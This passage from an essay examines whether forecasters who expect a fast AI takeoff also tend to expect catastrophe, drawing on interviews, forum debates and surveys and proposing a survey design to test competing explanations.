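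Only Shah gave gradual development as his main reason for optimism. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he expected it to let people correct AI systems as they went along, and he expected researchers to fix the underlying faults instead of patching them over and redeploying. He thought AI would fail in survivable ways before it could fail in an unsurvivable one. By "gradual" he meant AI twice as capable as a human, followed by AI three times and then four times as capable, even if the steps came quickly. He would worry if a company had the twofold version for a few months and then suddenly deployed one 10,000 times as capable.

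Gleave and Christiano also mentioned that researchers would probably solve problems as they came up. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, Gleave gives five reasons for his optimism. He assigns 40% of the weight to flaws in the traditional arguments for risk, 20% to the research community solving the problem naturally, and 20% to researchers becoming more interested as the danger gets closer. The remaining 20% covers his doubts about MIRI's version of the problem and his hope that better machine learning will make safety easier. He doesn't list gradual progress, although a research community needs time to respond.

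Hanson used gradual progress mainly to argue against working on the problem now. The original reason for starting early was that a sudden takeoff would leave no time to act once it began. Hanson thought that if progress is incremental, researchers can wait until they have a concrete design to study. He also thought AGI was probably centuries away, so his lack of alarm rests on his views about timelines as well as takeoff speed.

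Three of the four interviewees in the table relied on people fixing problems as they arise, and one of those three named gradual takeoff as his leading reason. The fourth used gradualness to argue for waiting. Shah's answers also show how much takeoff speed could affect one person's estimate. He put the chance of doom at 70% if takeoff is discontinuous, though he was far less sure of this than of his other figures. If he gave a discontinuity a 10% chance, it would account for 7 of his 10 percentage points of risk, and the chance of doom given a gradual takeoff would be about 3%. If he then raised his estimate of the chance of a discontinuity to 80% and changed nothing else, his total would rise to about 57%.

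Bergal's impression was that MIRI's researchers believed the opposite on both points, expecting human-level AI to arrive fast, perhaps discontinuously, and developers to patch faulty systems and redeploy them. Someone could hold the second belief without the first, by expecting ten years of gradual progress in which developers patch systems carelessly throughout.

### What a hand-picked sample can show

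The nine positions refute the claims that everyone who expects a fast takeoff also expects near-certain catastrophe and that nobody who expects a slow one is worried, since each claim fails with a single counterexample. They can't show how common the exceptions are, because these people aren't a random sample. A different choice of nine could make the link look perfect or absent.

AI Impacts also selected its interviewees for their optimism. Five optimists who expect gradual progress are little evidence of a link if most pessimists expect it too. A reader of the forum copy of *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* asked whether the interviewers also planned to talk to pessimists, which would provide the missing comparison. The statements were also made up to eighteen years apart, so a forecaster's 2019 view of takeoff may not be the one they hold alongside their current view of risk.

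Individual positions are more useful for suggesting why the two beliefs might go together, since people often explain their reasoning.

### One belief as a reason for the other

Kokotajlo, in a 2022 reply to Heninger's *Against a General Factor of Doom*, wrote that timelines, takeoff speeds and p(doom) should be "heavily correlated", and that he was surprised people's answers weren't more correlated. He linked short timelines and fast takeoff to risk because they leave little time.

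Kokotajlo also defended a link between timelines and takeoff, a pair Heninger had used as an example of one that people disagree about. As in Davidson's model, a slow takeoff brings AGI sooner for any given difficulty of building it, but if AGI is harder to build, timelines are longer and takeoff is slower. Kokotajlo thought the second effect was stronger. He recalled Christiano saying that if AGI came by 2030, takeoff would probably be extremely fast, which fits what Christiano said elsewhere about short timelines.

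If Kokotajlo is right, a correlation between belief in a fast takeoff and pessimism needs no psychological explanation, because it would result from people following an argument carefully. Shah reasons this way, since his estimate depends heavily on whether takeoff is discontinuous.

Other pessimists give speed less weight. In the same discussion, a reader called leogao said he mostly assumed a fast takeoff and put the chance of extinction above 90% if nobody solves alignment. But he also found takeoffs of months to a few years plausible and thought people would probably respond inadequately to those too. Someone like him holds both beliefs, but his pessimism depends little on takeoff being fast.

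Pessimism can also support belief in a fast takeoff. Under Christiano's output test, a takeoff that kills everyone before the economy transforms can't count as slow, so a survey using only this test would show a link partly by definition.

### A third belief behind both

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of algorithm, and he says this is why he disagrees with most safety researchers about both foom and doom. Such an algorithm could improve much faster than today's and make years of safety work on language models less relevant. Someone who adopted his view of algorithms might therefore become both more pessimistic and more inclined to expect a fast takeoff, even if they thought speed itself made little difference to the outcome.

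Richard Korzekwa proposed a broader belief of this kind in his reply to Heninger: that AGI is an "attractor state", which researchers on the current path will reach by default and with little warning. Someone who believes this has reason to expect short timelines and a fast takeoff, but also that alignment will be hard, that a failed first attempt will be disastrous and that governments will struggle to coordinate.

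But Korzekwa noticed that people with this cluster of views often hold others that it doesn't explain. He gave four examples:

- warning shots won't improve anyone's behaviour at all;
- someone will certainly put large resources into AGI, even against serious efforts to stop them;
- narrow AI has basically no strategic importance;
- the cost of computing will almost certainly keep falling at about its present rate.

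A more general belief that everything is hard to align, including institutions and civilisations, could explain some of these. Korzekwa still doubted the overall case for strong correlations. Kokotajlo replied that in theory the four should correlate only mildly with views on timelines and takeoff, and suggested measuring the actual correlations. Any correlation beyond the level expected in theory would be a rough measure of bias.

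The third factor might be a habit of thought rather than a belief about AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has tentatively suggested that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force above zero as arbitrarily strong. They assume that a feedback loop will be explosive, and that a regulation is worthless if it can't stop every dangerous project. The first assumption leads them to expect a fast takeoff, and the second makes them pessimistic about policy. Sceptics could have the reverse habit and treat any obstacle as permanent.

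### A general factor of doom

Heninger got his idea from a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage from climate change and had little confidence in current efforts to limit it were more opposed to geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet). He had expected the most worried experts to be the most open to other remedies. He guessed that an overall sense of doom shaped their answers to each question.

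He suspected that something similar happens with AI, and listed nine questions to test this. They include how long AGI will take, how hard the takeoff will be, how difficult it is to teach an AI values, whether minor alignment failures will come before catastrophic ones, and how difficult it is to design and enforce good governance. He thought it would be suspicious if all nine answers leaned the same way, but said he had only a vague impression that they do, and no good evidence.

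The climate result has other explanations. One reader suggested that experts who favour cutting emissions see geoengineering as a competing solution, which is not necessarily an error. Another pointed out that the survey measured opposition to geoengineering, and someone can oppose it because they think it will work well enough to weaken support for cutting emissions. A third quoted the survey's finding that experts were more supportive of geoengineering when they expected damage in their home country. That doesn't fit a general factor well, since expecting such damage should make an expert gloomier and therefore more opposed.

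Heninger made a brief check using the 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers. He compared three pairs of answers:

- the chance that technology would be advancing ten times as fast two years after human-level AI, against the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving;
- the chance that AI would be vastly smarter than people within two years of human-level AI, against the chance of human-level AI within 20 years;
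- the chance of human extinction from losing control of AI, against the chance of human-level AI within ten years.

None of the pairs looked correlated to him, though he gave no coefficients. Two of the pairs compared takeoff with timelines, and the third compared extinction with timelines. He never compared takeoff with extinction, so his check doesn't show whether those two are correlated. Even if each had zero correlation with timelines, their correlation with each other could be anything from −1 to 1.

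The check is weak evidence against a factor strong enough to shape answers about both timelines and risk, at least among machine-learning researchers. Heninger thought the survey was probably irrelevant to AI safety researchers, the people he suspected. He also couldn't tell whether the lack of correlation meant respondents had detailed models or no model at all. A chart of safety researchers' views seemed to show a correlation between two doom-related answers, with people bunched at the extremes, but it came with a warning that it was out of date and full of "huge outrageous errors".

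Leogao objected that if people have consistent models of AI, their answers to most of Heninger's nine questions should correlate, because several of the answers depend on the same underlying beliefs. If people reasoned well and shared their arguments, they would converge on most questions and be left with a few real disagreements. Korzekwa's four beliefs are a better test than Heninger's nine questions because even a defender of heavy correlation agreed that those beliefs should be only loosely connected to takeoff.

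Field's two clusters of beliefs have the same problem, because the views within each cluster logically support one another. None of the nine statements in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* was about takeoff.

### Communities that share a package of views

People also learn their views from colleagues, and choose colleagues who share them. *Existential risk from AI survey results* gives some idea of how far groups can differ. In the survey, 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk estimated the existential risk from humanity doing too little technical safety research. The mean estimate was 70% among the five who identified themselves as MIRI staff and about 19% among the other respondents. Five people are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is very large for people who work on the same problem and read many of the same arguments.

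If MIRI's staff also tended to expect a fast takeoff, as Bergal believed, then combining their answers with everyone else's would produce a correlation even if takeoff and risk were unrelated within each group. The gap could arise because people who already expect disaster apply to work at MIRI, because staff are persuaded after they arrive, or because they have studied the strongest arguments most closely. A single survey can't separate these causes.

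The interviews suggest that the groups weren't communicating their arguments well to each other. Shah said in 2019 that MIRI apparently still believed in a fast takeoff, but that he didn't have a clear picture of why. He said he expected MIRI's reasons to shift him toward that view. Gleave said it bothered him that he didn't know why others had reached different conclusions.

Alexander is unusually open about the social influences on his estimates. He mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on timelines, and prefers one member's later dates partly because he agrees with that member's worldview more in conversation. He also considered lowering his p(doom) after concluding that an international pause was 40% likely. He kept it at 20% for several substantive reasons, including that a pause might only delay the danger, but admitted that he might also be too attached to a number that sounds neither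 too high nor too low. If others do this too, some of the agreement within a community comes from a shared sense of which numbers sound reasonable.

People who lack the time to study growth models may do well to trust someone who has studied them. But if ten people defer to one forecaster, a survey would count eleven opinions when there is roughly one independent opinion.

### A survey that could tell these apart

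The four explanations predict different patterns, although more than one could be at work.

| If this explains the link | Answers should show |
|---|---|
| Belief in speed supports belief in risk | People give a higher risk for a fast takeoff than for a slow one, and those who expect a fast takeoff give much the same conditional risks as everyone else |
| A third belief supports both | The link mostly disappears among people who agree about that belief |
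| A general factor of doom | The link extends to questions with little logical connection to takeoff |
| Communities share a package | The link is strong between groups but weak within them, and newcomers acquire it over time |

Researchers would need to draw respondents at random from several populations, including academic machine learning, AI companies and safety organisations. They should define AGI and superintelligence, and ask how long it will take to get from one to the other. They should ask about discontinuities separately, because otherwise they couldn't tell Shah's worry about sudden jumps from a worry about short takeoffs.

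For the central questions, each respondent would estimate the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if takeoff lasts less than a year, and again if it lasts more than ten years. Researchers could then recalculate each person's p(doom), using the same odds of a fast takeoff for everyone but keeping each person's own risk estimates. The amount by which disagreement shrank would show how much of it came from different beliefs about speed.

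The question should also specify why the takeoff is slow, since Alexander notes that longer timelines and more warning shots would make both a pause and successful alignment more likely. In one version, AI research could have proved difficult, and in another, governments could have limited the supply of chips.

To test for a third belief, the survey would include questions on whether superintelligence will come from language models and whether AGI will arrive with little warning. To test for a general factor, it would cover Korzekwa's four beliefs and questions from other fields, such as the odds of a severe pandemic. Heninger wondered whether people who are gloomy about one field are gloomy about others. Questions about where respondents work, whose forecasts they trust and when they first met the arguments would help identify shared packages of beliefs. Surveying the same newcomers again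 two years later would help distinguish recruitment from persuasion.

An experiment would give better evidence of cause than any of these correlations. Field had each participant read one of four passages about AI, chosen at random, and recorded their beliefs before and afterwards. Researchers could use the same design with a passage that argues for a fast takeoff and never mentions danger. If the passage raised readers' probability of a fast takeoff by 10 percentage points, and they considered a fast takeoff 30 points riskier than a slow one, their p(doom) should rise by 3 points. A rise of 10 points would suggest that the passage had also changed their mood or some other belief.

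Detecting a change that small would take a large sample. The AI safety leaders' estimates in the 2026 survey had a standard deviation of 24 points. With that much variation, a study that compared only final answers would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Measuring how much each person's estimate changed would take fewer people, but people who have just written down a p(doom) may be reluctant to revise it.
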